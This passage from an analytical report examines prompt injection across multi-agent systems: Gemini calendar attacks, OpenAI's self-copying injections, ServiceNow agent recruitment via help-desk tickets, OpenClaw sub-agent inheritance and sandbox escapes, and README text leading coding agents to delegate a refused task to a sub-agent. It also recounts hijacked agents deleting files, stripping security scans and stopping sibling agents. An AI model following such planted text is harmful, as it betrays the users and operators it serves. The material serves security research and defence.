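Nassi and colleagues adapted a method from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. They rated each scenario's impact by the worst of its financial, operational, safety and privacy effects. Opening the windows is rated critical for its effect on privacy, because someone could photograph the user at home. The risk of burglary alone would have made it only severe.

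For likelihood, they scored six factors from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks, and took the average:

likelihood = (equipment + expertise + opportunity + knowledge + preparation time + user interaction) / 6

Most of the attacks need a laptop, a computer science graduate's skills, the victim's email address and less than a day of preparation. The attacker can strike at any time, and the victim only has to do something routine. The paper's scores for these six factors average (3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5, which makes the attacks "very likely", a rating that starts at 2.4. Phishing is only "likely" because it scores 0 for user interaction, since the victim still has to type in their details. The paper then uses a matrix to combine likelihood and impact into a risk level.

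"Very likely" describes how easily someone could mount the attack. None of the six factors measures how often Gemini follows the planted text, so the rating would be the same if the attack worked once in twenty tries.

The paper lists 14 scenarios, 10 of which (71%) carry a high risk or worse, but its abstract gives 73%. That figure would fit 11 out of 15, with the Zoom scenario counted twice because the researchers ran it from both an invitation and an email. They did count 15 exploits in the abstract for their CODE BLUE talk, *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025).

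### Google's response

The researchers reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025. Google asked for 90 days to prepare defences, and in June it gave them a statement for the paper. According to the statement, Gemini now asks for confirmation before risky operations that involve a user's Workspace data, several applications or a connected device, and Google has improved its removal of suspicious links and deployed classifiers that look for planted instructions. Google described the scenarios as "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on its live product.

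Asking the user to confirm an action is well suited to stopping these attacks. Someone who has just said thanks for a list of meetings, and is then asked whether to open the windows, has an obvious reason to refuse. Confirmation would help less if the attacker chose an action that seemed to follow from the user's question. Google reports that the defences held when it reran the researchers' prompts and many variations in internal tests, but its statement includes no failure rates.

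The lower ratings in the table are estimates by Nassi and colleagues for their own package of defences, not test results for Google's changes. The package combines isolation between agents, limits on chains of calls, fixed rules for spotting abnormal text, user confirmation when outside data is involved, and a comparison of what the assistant would do with and without that data. They assumed that getting past all of this would take an AI expert with a cluster of specialised processors, inside knowledge of the defences and months of work. On that assumption, the average score falls to 7/6, or about 1.17, just under the 1.2 at which an attack becomes "moderately likely". If a single specialised server were enough instead of a cluster, the score would rise to 1.33, and all six scenarios now rated medium would go back to high.

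Parts of the package also look weak against the attack in the same paper. Gemini already kept its agents' contexts separate and let only the orchestrator start them. A limit of one agent per turn wouldn't stop delayed invocation, which calls the Calendar agent in one turn and the Home agent in the next. The comparison is more promising, because a "thanks" wouldn't open the windows without the hostile title.

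### Planted text that copies itself

In September 2026, OpenAI reported a kind of injection that spreads without calling another agent. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes an agent that followed planted text and copied it into its own output, where another agent might read it. This happened only in simulated tool calls during training and evaluation.

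OpenAI uses a model called GPT-Red to attack its other models. According to OpenAI, GPT-Red sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again, much as a human tester would. In June 2026, during adversarial training of GPT-5.6, OpenAI also began requiring GPT-Red's injections to make the target model repeat them on a public output channel, according to *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a report in the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS.

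In the simplest example, a user asks an agent to answer an email from a personal trainer's assistant and book a session. The email contains hidden instructions to reply in Spanish and quote the whole message. The agent complies, so its reply includes the hidden instructions. If the recipient's agent reads the reply, it may follow them too.

Other examples did more damage. In one, the user wanted a spreadsheet made from a dataset, and a fake system warning in the data led the agent to delete a folder of reports and copy the attack into a file. In another, a fake note about the agent's condensed history led it to remove a security scan from a build script. In a third, a series of seemingly related messages in the workplace chat service Slack drew the agent away from its task until it reposted the injection. The email and file examples targeted a research model based on the small GPT-5.4-mini,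 and the Slack example targeted GPT-5.5. Cross notes that the published examples show one agent making a copy, so they don't establish that the text would survive a chain of agents.

The Gemini attacks work through delegation. The hostile title stays in one calendar, and the harm depends on which agents and apps that user's assistant can call. A self-copying injection needs only one agent that can both read and write, and its reach depends on who receives what the agent writes. Restricting which agents the orchestrator may call would not stop the attack in the email example, because the user had asked for a reply to be sent. Even a user who checked the reply first might notice only the Spanish, since email programs routinely quote earlier messages.

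The worm in the Gemini study would spread partly through the assistant and partly through the attacker's server. The planted text would get the assistant to leak the user's contacts through the browser, and the server would then send the same text to those contacts. Blocking the assistant's calls to the browser would stop the spread, because the server would not receive the contacts.

杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 上线新站披露多起智能体失控事件*, quotes OpenAI's researchers as saying they published the result because this type of injection is new, not because of a real incident. The general idea dates to at least 2024, when Cohen and Nassi, two of the three researchers behind the Gemini study, worked with a colleague to describe Morris II, a worm that spread between AI applications. OpenAI adds the finding that an automated attacker can discover self-copying text when given copying as a goal. The company now includes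 that goal in GPT-Red's attacks on future models and, CBINEWS reports, expects those models to resist such text better.

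## A ServiceNow agent that recruits a more powerful one

In Malla and Siby's Telephone Loop, the attacker first had to find out which agents a team contained. On ServiceNow, an attacker could skip that step because the platform searched for a suitable agent. Companies use ServiceNow to run help desks and other office work, and its generative AI product, Now Assist, comes with ready-made agents. In November 2025, AppOmni, which sells security software for online business platforms, reported that text in a help-desk ticket could lead a Now Assist agent with a simple job to recruit one that could change records.

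### How Now Assist finds an agent

A Now Assist agent is a set of instructions for a language model, together with tools for a particular job. ServiceNow's *Explore Now Assist AI agents* gives the example of a password reset, in which one agent interprets the request, a second verifies the account, a third runs a security check and a fourth resets the password. A company can define such a sequence in advance as a workflow. Agent discovery lets agents cooperate without a predefined workflow. If an agent can't complete a request alone, the platform looks for another that can.

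AppOmni lists three conditions for this, all of which the default settings met. The language model has to support discovery, which both models available at the time did. The agents have to belong to the same team, and Now Assist automatically groups agents into one team when a company deploys them to the same chat assistant, often without anyone noticing. Each agent also has to be marked as discoverable, which Now Assist does when a company publishes it.

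In the background, the ReAct Engine then passes information between agents and assigns them tasks. When it needs an agent for a task, a component called the Orchestrator searches the team's discoverable agents for the best match. (Together, the two components make up an orchestrator in the usual sense of the word.) According to AppOmni, the search depends on team membership and suitability for the task, but not on who wrote the text that led to the task.

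### One ticket copied into another

Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of research, deployed several agents to a chat channel that only an administrator could use. Two of them, both supplied by ServiceNow, are relevant here. One categorised help-desk incidents by reading and summarising tickets. The other, the Record Management agent, could read, create and update records in a group of related tables, including those that hold tickets.

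Costello also set up a user who could file tickets but couldn't read other people's. From that account, he filed a ticket and used its description field to instruct any agent reading it. The agent had to copy the description of a second, restricted ticket into the first before it could finish its own task. If it couldn't do this itself, it was to look for other agents that could.

The administrator then ran the categorising agent on the planted ticket. That agent's job was to read and summarise, so the Record Management agent copied the restricted text into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read it.

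The attacker used a ticket both to deliver the instructions and to receive the stolen data. This required no email, web link or outside server, so a filter on outgoing traffic would not have caught it. The access rules on the restricted ticket worked as configured, blocking the attacker but allowing the administrator's agent to read it. Similar instructions could be placed in any record field that one person fills in and another person's agent reads. Help desks have many of these fields, and the people who process tickets often have more rights than the people who file them.

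In other tests, more complex instructions led an agent to give a malicious user new roles, including administrator. Costello could also use an agent to email data out if the platform could send external email. AppOmni reports these as demonstrations and gives no success rate.

### Whose permissions the recruited agent used

The Record Management agent was more powerful than the categorising agent because it had more tools, but its identity was no more privileged. According to AppOmni, Now Assist agents by default run with the privileges of the user who started the interaction, not those of whoever wrote the planted text. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents* describes the same default, which it calls "dynamic user". In the demonstration, both agents therefore acted with the administrator's rights.

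The attacker's own account couldn't open the restricted ticket, but the attack let the attacker direct an agent that could. The recruited agent was a confused deputy that misused the administrator's authority, though it could do nothing the administrator wasn't already allowed to do. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* describes low-privileged agents recruiting higher-privileged ones, which is misleading for the default configuration.

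The default also means that the attacker's gain depends on who asks an agent to read the planted text. If a colleague with as few rights as the attacker had asked an agent to read the planted ticket, the recruited agent could not have opened the restricted ticket. The attack in the role-assignment test is more serious, because an attacker who becomes an administrator keeps those rights after the agents have finished.

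ServiceNow also lets customers run an agent as an "AI user", an identity with fixed roles. ServiceNow suggests this for agents that need more rights than the person calling them. An attacker who recruited such an agent could gain rights that even the user who triggered the text didn't have. AppOmni's demonstration did not test this.

### Second-order injection and the protection feature

AppOmni calls the technique second-order prompt injection. The definition in CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* matches that of indirect prompt injection. The name echoes second-order SQL injection, in which a database stores hostile input that causes harm only when a later query uses it. A ticket that merely made the categorising agent write a false summary would also qualify, because "second-order" doesn't refer to the second agent.

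Costello's attack worked even though he kept ServiceNow's prompt injection protection switched on throughout his tests. The protection is part of a component called Now Assist Guardian. ServiceNow's *Now Assist Guardian* describes a language model trained to recognise techniques such as role playing, persuasion and instructions to ignore other instructions, and warns that it may miss some attempts. The attack may have been hard to recognise because the request in the planted ticket was for ordinary record-keeping, presented as a step in the administrator's own task. The false error messages in the Cornell Tech experiments had a similar advantage.

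But enabling the protection didn't necessarily block attacks. The July 2025 version of ServiceNow's *Configure prompt injection attack protection* describes a feature that detects and logs attacks, with blocking as an option. AppOmni says that the protection was enabled, but not whether blocking was. The detector may have missed the planted text, in which case ServiceNow would need a better detector. Or it may have logged the text without stopping the agents, in which case a customer could have turned on blocking.

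By March 2026, ServiceNow's documentation listed blocking and logging as the default for most of Now Assist's built-in functions. Administrators still had to configure the protection themselves for custom functions and some platform ones. But ServiceNow's general page on Guardian, updated the same day, still describes logging as the default and advises customers to review the logs for a while before turning on blocking.

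### Intended behaviour or unsafe defaults

AppOmni and ServiceNow agree on what the product does but disagree about whether its defaults are acceptable. The Hacker News quotes Costello as saying that the finding "isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behaviour under certain default options. ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation to make the risks clearer.

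ServiceNow's view is defensible. Customers use agents partly because agents can pass work to one another, administrators control all the relevant settings, and by default a recruited agent stays within the permissions of the person using it. Turning discovery off for everyone would take a useful feature away from companies whose agents read only trusted text.

AppOmni's objection is strongest against automatic grouping. An administrator who publishes two agents to the same chat assistant has decided that users may talk to both, but may not want text read by one agent to be able to activate the other. AppOmni says many administrators don't know that the components behind discovery exist, so they can hardly have weighed the risk.

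The defaults may not be enough for the whole attack, though. AppOmni says the attack succeeds only when tools run without human approval, which isn't one of the three defaults it lists. When Costello examined the Record Management agent for AppOmni's report on a separate flaw, its tool for creating records was in supervised mode, which requires approval. The two reports don't contradict each other, because the demonstration relied on reading and updating records instead. But neither report establishes how many customers had a vulnerable combination of settings, so Costello's evidence doesn't fully support his warning that companies not closely examining their configurations are "likely already at risk".

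On the day it published the finding, AppOmni (2025) also announced AgentGuard, a feature of its security platform that it says stops such attacks on ServiceNow. This commercial interest is a reason to be cautious about its claims of how widespread the danger is. It casts less doubt on the mechanism, since ServiceNow confirmed that its own product behaves this way.

### Settings that reduce the risk

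AppOmni recommends separate teams, monitoring, and supervised mode for powerful tools, and it advises against a setting that overrides supervision. ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference* and other documentation describe further controls. Each control reduces the convenience that makes the agents attractive.

| Setting | What it does | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised mode for tools that change records or send email | A person must approve each action | Jobs can't finish unattended, and people may approve requests without reading them |
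| Autonomous override left off, as it is by default | Supervised tools stay supervised | Some workflows stop to wait for approval |
| Separate teams for separate jobs | Agents that read tickets can't recruit agents that edit records | Administrators must plan the teams, and some requests need a purpose-built workflow |
| "Discoverable" turned off for a powerful agent | The Orchestrator can't select that agent | Users can't reach it just by describing what they want |
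| Agent discovery turned off in Virtual Agent, ServiceNow's chatbot | The chatbot answers questions without using agents | Users lose the agents in that chat |
| Role filtering | An agent inherits only approved roles from its user | Builders must predict which roles it needs, and legitimate tasks may fail |

Supervised mode is a good defence against the demonstrated attack for the same reason that confirmation is a good defence against the Gemini attacks. Categorising a ticket doesn't obviously require copying text from a different one. In September 2026 ServiceNow's *Add tools and information to an AI agent* also recommended this mode for sensitive or critical actions. The mode offers little protection if the attacker controls the conversation in which the agent asks for approval. In the separate flaw that Costello reported, an attacker could impersonate an administrator and also send the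 approval.

Putting agents on separate teams limits the damage from an injection but doesn't prevent it, as AppOmni acknowledges. A hijacked agent can still misuse its own tools and recruit the other agents on its team. Role filtering would help more against the role-assignment attack than against the ticket-copying attack, because an agent that manages tickets has to read and edit them but doesn't need the right to appoint administrators.

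Restricting who may start an agent would not have stopped the demonstration, because only the administrator could use those agents already. ServiceNow's documentation warns customers that access control lists determine who can invoke an agent, while the agent's identity and role filter determine what it can do afterwards.

AppOmni suggests monitoring agents by comparing the original task with the tools they used. A request to categorise a ticket would stand out if it ended with an edit to the ticket's description. But unless the monitor can interrupt the run, the attacker may have the data before anyone reads the alert.

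### Known abuse and later changes

No attack of this kind on a ServiceNow customer is publicly known. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products hosted by MIT, lists AppOmni's finding as "risk research, not an incident report". Two other ServiceNow cases are easily confused with this finding. The first is the impersonation flaw, CVE-2025-12420. ServiceNow patched most of the systems it hosts against that flaw in October 2025, and CyberScoop reported in January 2026 that the company said it had no evidence of exploitation. In the second, which ServiceNow disclosed in June 2026, someone accessed customer data. Fadilpašić (2026), in *ServiceNow reveals security issue affecting customer data*, attributes this to a bug in a programming interface.

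ServiceNow removed the Record Management agent as part of its response to the impersonation flaw, probably before AppOmni published the recruitment finding in November. Customers can no longer reproduce the demonstration with the same two supplied agents, but AppOmni points out that companies can build equally powerful ones.

Other changes affect access more than recruitment. ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents release notes* list role filtering, called "role masking", and a rule, which existing customers must opt in to, that newly activated systems deny access to an agent until an administrator grants it. The rule governs who may invoke an agent, so an administrator with access could still trigger a planted ticket.

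In May 2026 ServiceNow demonstrated a kill switch that revokes an agent's permissions and traces its actions across the systems it has accessed. The demonstration used a simulated prompt injection instructing an agent to set shipping charges to one dollar (Fortune, 2026). The switch could limit a continuing attack, but an agent can copy one ticket into another in a single run, possibly before anyone uses the switch.

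ServiceNow is not known to have changed automatic grouping or default discoverability. According to its 2026 developer documentation, new agents are still available by default in the Now Assist panel and Virtual Agent. ServiceNow's *Managing AI agents in Assistant Designer*, updated in March 2026, shows administrators how to choose which chat assistants an agent is discoverable in and how to turn discoverability off.

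## What a new sub-agent inherits in OpenClaw

The ServiceNow agent that copied the restricted ticket already existed when the attacker filed a request. OpenClaw, a personal agent people talk to through chat services such as Discord, instead creates new sub-agents as it works. In *When Child Inherits*, Cai, Zhang and Hei use a formal model and four demonstrations to examine how much an attacker who has taken over one agent gains from what its sub-agents inherit.

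Creating sub-agents is routine in OpenClaw. By September 2026, the main agent's default instructions were to delegate anything more involved than a direct reply, according to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool reference*.

### Memory that passes from parent to child

In the model, every sub-agent has exactly one parent, so the agents form a tree with the main agent at the root. An agent's memory is whatever it can draw on when it reasons, including the conversation so far, documents it retrieves and notes from earlier sessions. A parent can give a new child all of its memory, part of it or none. Some sub-agents are session-based and hold a conversation over many turns. Others are task-oriented and start from a prepared prompt, do one job and return the result.

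Cai and colleagues then set out what a secure system should guarantee. A child should hold no more of its parent's memory than the chosen mode allows. Only an agent's parent or the main agent should be able to stop it. A child's access should also stay within what its role needs:

Access(b) ⊆ τ(ρ(b))

Here *b* is the child, ρ(b) is its role, and τ(ρ(b)) is the set of tools and services that the role requires. This applies the principle of least privilege when one agent creates another.

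The main result concerns a system that copies the parent's whole memory into every child. If m(a) is the parent's memory and m(b) is the child's, then:

m(b) = m(a)

Each sub-agent copies its parent's memory, so text planted in the main agent's memory passes to its children and then to their children. A single injection into the main agent therefore reaches every descendant.

The argument is valid, but it applies to few agents under OpenClaw's defaults. According to OpenClaw's documentation from May 2026, sub-agents can't create their own sub-agents unless the owner raises a limit, and an agent can have at most five active children by default. With these settings, "every descendant" means only the main agent's direct children. The result matters more if an owner allows the maximum of five generations, with up to 20 active children per agent.

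It also describes spread only from parent to child. If the compromised agent is a sub-agent that reads email, one of the paper's examples, copying memory at creation endangers no other agent until that sub-agent has children. To reach its parent or siblings, the text needs another route, such as the report the sub-agent sends back when it finishes. OpenClaw handles part of this report more carefully than the systems that Triedman and colleagues attacked. The harness records whether the run succeeded, failed or timed out, so a sub-agent can write a false error message in the body of its report but can't change the status beside it.

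### The popcorn trigger

To test whether memory spreads, the researchers gave the main agent a harmless rule to read a certain file in a shared folder and report its contents whenever a message contained the word "popcorn". After checking that the rule worked, they had the main agent create a sub-agent whose only job was to tell jokes about history. They told the sub-agent nothing about the word or the file. They then changed the file's contents and sent the sub-agent a message containing "popcorn". It read the file and reported the new contents.

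An attacker could use the same arrangement with a private file and a more common trigger word, much as the Gemini attack ran when the user said "thanks". The user would have no reason to expect a joke-telling agent to open files.

Cai and colleagues call the inheritance "live" because the sub-agent reported the updated file, but any agent that opens a file sees its current contents. The sub-agent only had to inherit the rule from its parent, and a single copy of the rule made when the sub-agent was created would explain the result equally well.

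The rule also had an advantage over most planted text, because the researchers set it up in the main agent's own session, where it presumably entered at the user level. Text from a hostile web page enters at the lower tool level, and copying the conversation doesn't necessarily raise it. The demonstration is good evidence that a child can receive and follow a rule meant for its parent, but weaker evidence that the child would follow instructions from an inherited web page.

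### How the rule reached the joke-teller

The paper attributes the result to the child receiving the parent's complete state, including its chat history. According to OpenClaw's documentation, however, ordinary sub-agents start with an empty conversation by default, and an older edition lists only two files that the harness loads into them, AGENTS.md and TOOLS.md.

The use of Discord may explain the difference. A user can keep talking to one sub-agent in its own Discord thread, and by May 2026 OpenClaw started such sub-agents with a copy of the parent's conversation by default. The researchers worked on Discord and used session-based sub-agents. If the rule reached the sub-agent this way, the copying was intended, and the weakness is that a sub-agent meant to tell jokes was started in a mode designed for continuing an earlier discussion. The older documentation doesn't mention this mode,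 so it may not have existed in the version they tested.

The rule could also have reached the joke-teller through a file. OpenClaw's model decides whether to leave information in the chat or save it, for example in a memory file called MEMORY.md. OpenClaw's release notes from late May 2026 list a change that limits new sub-agents to AGENTS.md and TOOLS.md by default, which excludes memory, user and identity files. The documentation already described this limit, so some earlier versions probably loaded more than it said. A third possibility is that the main agent mentioned the rule in the joke-teller's brief.

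The paper describes no test that would distinguish these explanations, and the right fix depends on which is correct. Starting every sub-agent with an empty conversation wouldn't help if the rule was in a file. Even after the May change, text planted in AGENTS.md would reach each new sub-agent.

### Tools and credentials

Planted text does more damage if the agent that inherits it can act on it. By default, OpenClaw's sub-agents get every tool except a few for managing sessions and the system. They can use the browser, files and plugins, and also the command line if the owner has enabled it. The owner can restrict these tools, but OpenClaw doesn't choose them based on the sub-agent's task.

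Sub-agents also get the main agent's stored logins, which OpenClaw adds to their own as a fallback. OpenClaw's documentation from May 2026 says that fully separate logins are "not supported yet". This is the best supported of the paper's claims about inheritance, because OpenClaw describes it as part of the design.

To show the lack of limits, the researchers put a malicious program on the machine and gave it the name of an audio file. They created a sub-agent for an unrelated purpose, then told it to make the file executable, run it and set it to start at login. The sub-agent did all three without OpenClaw asking for confirmation, and the program started automatically when the user next logged in.

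### Outdated copies and sibling agents

A child's copy of its parent's memory goes out of date as soon as the parent's memory changes. If the parent creates a child while its own memory contains planted text, later deleting that text from the parent's memory leaves it in the child's copy, and the child may keep following it. A user's later correction to the parent wouldn't reach the child either. Giving the child only part of the parent's memory doesn't solve this, because that part can go out of date too.

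The demonstration tests something slightly different from inheritance. The main agent checked that a shared file contained the word "SAFE" and recorded the successful check in a second file. A sub-agent named "clown" then overwrote the first file with "COMPROMISED", which left the record out of date. Two ordinary programs sharing a file can fail in this way without any inheritance. A closer test would have deleted planted text from the main agent and then checked whether its sub-agent kept obeying that text.

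To test the last weakness, the researchers used two sub-agents created by the main agent, one that reported the price of bitcoin every half hour and another that updated the price every ten seconds. They told the first sub-agent to stop the second, and it did, although it wasn't the second's parent. Losing a bitcoin tracker does little harm and its owner would probably notice, but an attacker could use the same power to stop an agent that was checking other agents' work. Cai and colleagues suggest that the compromised agent might then take over the stopped agent's job.

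### Why Agent Zero and Hermes pass on less

The paper compares OpenClaw with two other open-source agents, Agent Zero and Hermes. The other two create only task-oriented sub-agents, which start from a prompt written for their role instead of a copy of the parent's memory. The paper bases this comparison on the three systems' designs, since all four demonstrations ran on OpenClaw.

With a narrow prompt, planted text reaches a child only if the parent includes it, and a grandchild only if the child includes it again. If each parent independently passed the text on half the time, it would reach half of the children and a quarter of the grandchildren. If parents copied everything, it would reach all of them. The real figures would depend on the attacker, who can write text that seems relevant to every task. A parent that treats the attacker's request as part of the job can also still copy it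 into a narrow prompt.

Agent Zero and Hermes share only some of the other weaknesses. The bitcoin attack has no equivalent in either system because neither has session-based sub-agents. Outdated information remains a problem in both, because a correction to the parent doesn't reach a sub-agent that is already working. Neither system ties a sub-agent's tools to its role, but both give it fewer ways to interact. Hermes also looks for certain keywords and asks the user before running critical commands. Cai and colleagues object that this makes users responsible for security and protects the operating system more than the files in the agent's workspace.

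They attribute both systems' better results mostly to missing features. Sub-agents inherit little by convention, but no rule enforces this, so a developer who later added long-running sub-agents could widen inheritance without noticing. That seems right, but the protection is still real for people who use these systems now.

### Demonstrations without success rates

In the demonstrations, the researchers wrote the agents' instructions themselves, telling one sub-agent to run the disguised program and another to stop its sibling. This is a reasonable shortcut for studying what a harness allows a compromised agent to do. If OpenClaw doesn't stop a sub-agent that its user has told to misbehave, it probably won't stop one that an attacker has misled. But the demonstrations don't test whether planted text can get the model to misbehave, which determines whether an attack begins at all.

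The paper also describes its OpenClaw installation as "stock", although the researchers had turned on command-line access to make the agents more capable. Many owners would do the same, since agents can do much less without it. But the disguised program needed that access, so the demonstration applies only to owners who have granted it.

The researchers repeated their tests with models from five more companies, including GPT-5.2-Codex, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus, and report finding the same weaknesses with all five. They don't say how many attempts they made or how many failed, so these results aren't comparable to the success rates other researchers have measured on coding agents.

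Cai and colleagues conclude from the agreement between models that changing the model "provides no meaningful security improvement". There is reason to doubt this, because they disguised the malicious program as an audio file to get around the model vendor's safeguards, which they would hardly have needed to do if the model made no difference. The results do support the narrower claim that the limits are missing from the harness and a better model won't add them.

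### Fixing rights at creation and filtering memory

Each proposed fix restores one of the guarantees in the model. Cai and colleagues explain what each fix would have done in the demonstrations, but they report no tests of a working version.

An Agent Capability Registry would set a sub-agent's rights according to its role when its parent creates it, and no agent could change them afterwards. Ordinary software would check every tool call against the registry and refuse any that the sub-agent's rights don't cover. An attacker might still persuade a joke-telling agent to try to run a program, but the call would fail. Better-written planted text wouldn't change that, because the check doesn't involve the model's judgement.

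The registry relies on sensible roles, but a compromised parent could register its child under a broader role than the task needs. A role that includes the command line is also hard to restrict through the registry, which checks which tool an agent calls but not what the command does.

The paper adds a rule that parents can't grant rights they lack, which stops a restricted agent from gaining access by creating a stronger child. Under this rule, an orchestrator with few tools couldn't create a specialist, such as an agent that runs code, unless it held the same rights itself, which would make it a more valuable target. A system could avoid this by separating the right to grant a tool from the right to use it. The rule restricts OpenClaw's main agent very little, because that agent can already do almost everything.

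Filtered memory would replace the full copy. The system divides the parent's memory into segments and labels each one by sensitivity, for example as public, task-local or privileged. A child then receives only what its role is cleared to see:

m(b) = { s ∈ m(a) : label(s) ≤ clearance(ρ(b)) }

The popcorn rule would be labelled "task-local", which is above the joke-teller's clearance, so the child would never receive it. Text from a hostile web page is harder to filter, because the labels rank secrecy and planted text is usually not secret. A paragraph from a public page could reasonably be labelled "public", and the filter would then pass it to every child. This design would do more to keep a parent's private data from a compromised child than to keep planted text from an uncompromised one. Labels that recorded where text came from, as Trail of Bits recommends, would work better against planted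 text. The paper leaves the accuracy of labelling to future work.

An append-only revocation log that parents and children can all read would deal with outdated copies. When a parent withdraws a segment of its memory, the log records which segment and when. A child checks the log before acting on anything it inherited and ignores withdrawn segments. Someone still has to notice the planted text before the parent can withdraw it. By then, a child may have rewritten the text in its own notes, and withdrawing the original segment wouldn't necessarily cover the new version.

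As written, the rule would not invalidate the false record in the paper's own demonstration. It invalidates a segment only if the log contains a "revoke" entry, but overwriting the "SAFE" file would produce an "update" entry. According to the paper's explanation of the demonstration, an update is sufficient, and the rule should probably say so too. Cai and colleagues also recognise that a model might respond badly to a warning that its information is out of date. They suggest a stricter version in which the harness refuses to save a result based on an outdated segment.

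### Flaws that OpenClaw has patched

Security advisories confirm that new sub-agents in OpenClaw could bypass limits that applied to their parents. These flaws concern access and control, and they do not prove the paper's claim about copied memory.

Several flaws involve the sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what an agent's programs can reach. In versions up to 2026.2.26, a sandboxed session could escape its sandbox by creating a sub-agent under another agent whose sandbox was off. GitHub's *GHSA-P7GR-F84W-HQG5* (2026) rates the flaw as moderate and lists 2026.3.1 as the version that rejects such requests. The attack worked only if the owner had allowed agents to create sub-agents under one another.

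A day after that advisory, GitLab's *GHSA-474h-prjg-mmw3* (2026) described a similar escape through ACP, an interface that OpenClaw uses to run outside agents such as Claude Code. OpenClaw added a check to stop sandboxed sessions from creating ACP children with the usual tool. Six days later, GitLab's *GHSA-9q36-67vc-rrwg* (2026) reported that a chat command skipped this check and could still start an ACP session outside the sandbox. GitHub's *GHSA-Q3JJ-46PQ-826R* (2026) reported that, in versions up to 2026.4.21, ACP children could also lose the limits on their restricted parent, such as how many children it could create and which agents it could target.

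These patches are a good argument for something like the registry. OpenClaw had several ways to create a child, and its developers had to add the same kind of check to each. If every request had gone through one checkpoint, they could have fixed the rule once.

GitHub's *GHSA-4w7m-58cg-cmff* (2026) describes the flaw closest to the bitcoin demonstration. A sandboxed sub-agent could stop a sibling or, more seriously, steer it into using its own broader tools. OpenClaw checked these requests against the parent's authority, so the child could control whatever its parent could. The advisory rates the severity 8.8 out of 10. Since version 2026.3.11, an agent can control only its own descendants. GitLab's *CVE-2026-32918* (2026), published the same day, describes a related flaw that let a sandboxed sub-agent inspect or change the session state of its parent or a sibling.

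The researchers say they tested "Version 3.13", which is probably 2026.3.13 and would already have included that patch. The bitcoin reporter may therefore have stopped its sibling another way, perhaps through the command line. The paper says the reporter acted through its "reasoning layer" rather than a discrete tool call, but reasoning can't end another agent's run unless some software carries out the decision. If the reporter used the command line, withholding it would have prevented the attack, but checking OpenClaw's own stop command would not. By September 2026, OpenClaw stated that a sub-agent at the bottom of the tree can't use the sub-agent management tool to cancel another session's work.

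A later advisory, GitLab's *GHSA-6c4r-g249-wv3c* (2026), covers a smaller leak in which a sandboxed parent could reveal the real location of the user's workspace in its child's prompt.

The popcorn result would probably not qualify for an advisory. A March 2026 copy of OpenClaw's security policy excludes prompt injection that doesn't also get past a boundary such as the sandbox, as well as reports that depend on write access to trusted local files, including MEMORY.md. OpenClaw's *Security* describes one trust boundary for each gateway, the central program of an installation. A parent and its child normally sit inside the same boundary. Cai, Zhang and Hei reported their findings to the maintainers of the affected systems before publication. When OpenClaw stopped loading memory files into new sub-agents by default in late May, it listed this among the release's ordinary changes rather than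 its fixes.

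## Repository files that make coding agents delegate

Cai, Zhang and Hei gave harmful instructions directly to OpenClaw's sub-agents, so their demonstrations did not show whether planted text could lead an agent to the same actions. In August 2026, He and colleagues tested this on coding agents. They planted text in a code repository, asked an agent to set up the project, and recorded whether it passed the attacker's task to a sub-agent and whether the sub-agent carried it out. This is the most direct test so far of a sub-agent spawning attack, because the harness starts a new agent and that agent does the attacker's work.

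### How a line in a README becomes a user's request

When a programmer downloads a stranger's project and asks a coding agent to get it running, the agent reads the README first, as a person would, and follows the set-up steps, most of which involve running something. An agent that treated every instruction in a repository as an attack couldn't set up the project, so it has to judge which instructions are part of the work.

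In the experiments, one step was to run a script written by the attacker, and the repository also gave the agent a reason to leave that step to a sub-agent. The main agent read this text with an ordinary file-reading or search tool. If it went along with the suggestion, it wrote the task into a brief, and the harness presented that brief to a new sub-agent as a user message. With *c* standing for the attacker's task, the escalation is:

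⟨tool, c⟩ → delegation → ⟨user, c⟩

The study counts escalations and successful attacks separately.

The sub-agent receives the attacker's task with no sign of where the main agent got it. This is a problem even if the attacker's sentence never formally moves to a higher instruction level. The main agent wrote the brief, and the user authorised the main agent to act. The scheme used by He and colleagues gives a model's own output no instruction level, so the attacker's sentence arguably stays at the tool level, while the brief is a new sentence, by a trusted author, that starts at the user level. A harness couldn't solve the problem just by giving briefs a lower level, because a sub-agent that gave its brief no more weight than a web page would have no task to do.

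A README is also the least privileged kind of file an attacker could use. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* traces 282 sources from which 12 harnesses fill a model's context. Of these, 183 (65%) enter at the system level and only 30 at the tool level. Project instruction files such as AGENTS.md enter at the user or system level, depending on the harness. An attacker who can change one of those files doesn't need a sub-agent to reach a high instruction level. He and colleagues required every attack in their experiments to start at the tool level because they wanted to measure the rise in level, but real attackers don't have to start there.

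### The same request, refused and then carried out

Before the main experiments, the researchers compared two runs of Codex on GPT-5.5. The repository contained a server that would let other people run commands on the user's machine, and this was clear from its source code. Codex had full access, so its actions ran without anyone's approval.

In the first run, the attacker used the repository's text to try to get the main agent itself to start the server. The agent looked at the code, saw that it would accept arbitrary commands, and refused. In the other run, the text led the main agent to give the job to a sub-agent, which said it would run the script directly and did.

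This pairing is the most persuasive evidence in the paper, because the model and the server stayed the same and only the route changed. A model that couldn't recognise the danger would have started the server both times. But this is a single pair, and the paper doesn't report how often each outcome occurred. The two runs also differ in more than the label on the request. The agent that refused had read the server's code. In the delegated run, the main agent only had to pass the job to a sub-agent to carry out, and the paper doesn't describe either agent inspecting the code.

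### Six harnesses and 13 objectives

He and colleagues ran their main experiments on six coding agents, each paired with one model, usually from the same company. The user always made a harmless request, to configure and start a to-do list application. The attacker had one of 13 goals. Four concerned confidentiality, such as stealing a service's secret key, and three concerned integrity, such as installing a false security certificate. Another four involved disrupting or misusing the machine, for example by deleting a database. The last two would give the attacker lasting remote control. A successful attacker would go from being able to write files in a repository to running programs with the user's rights.

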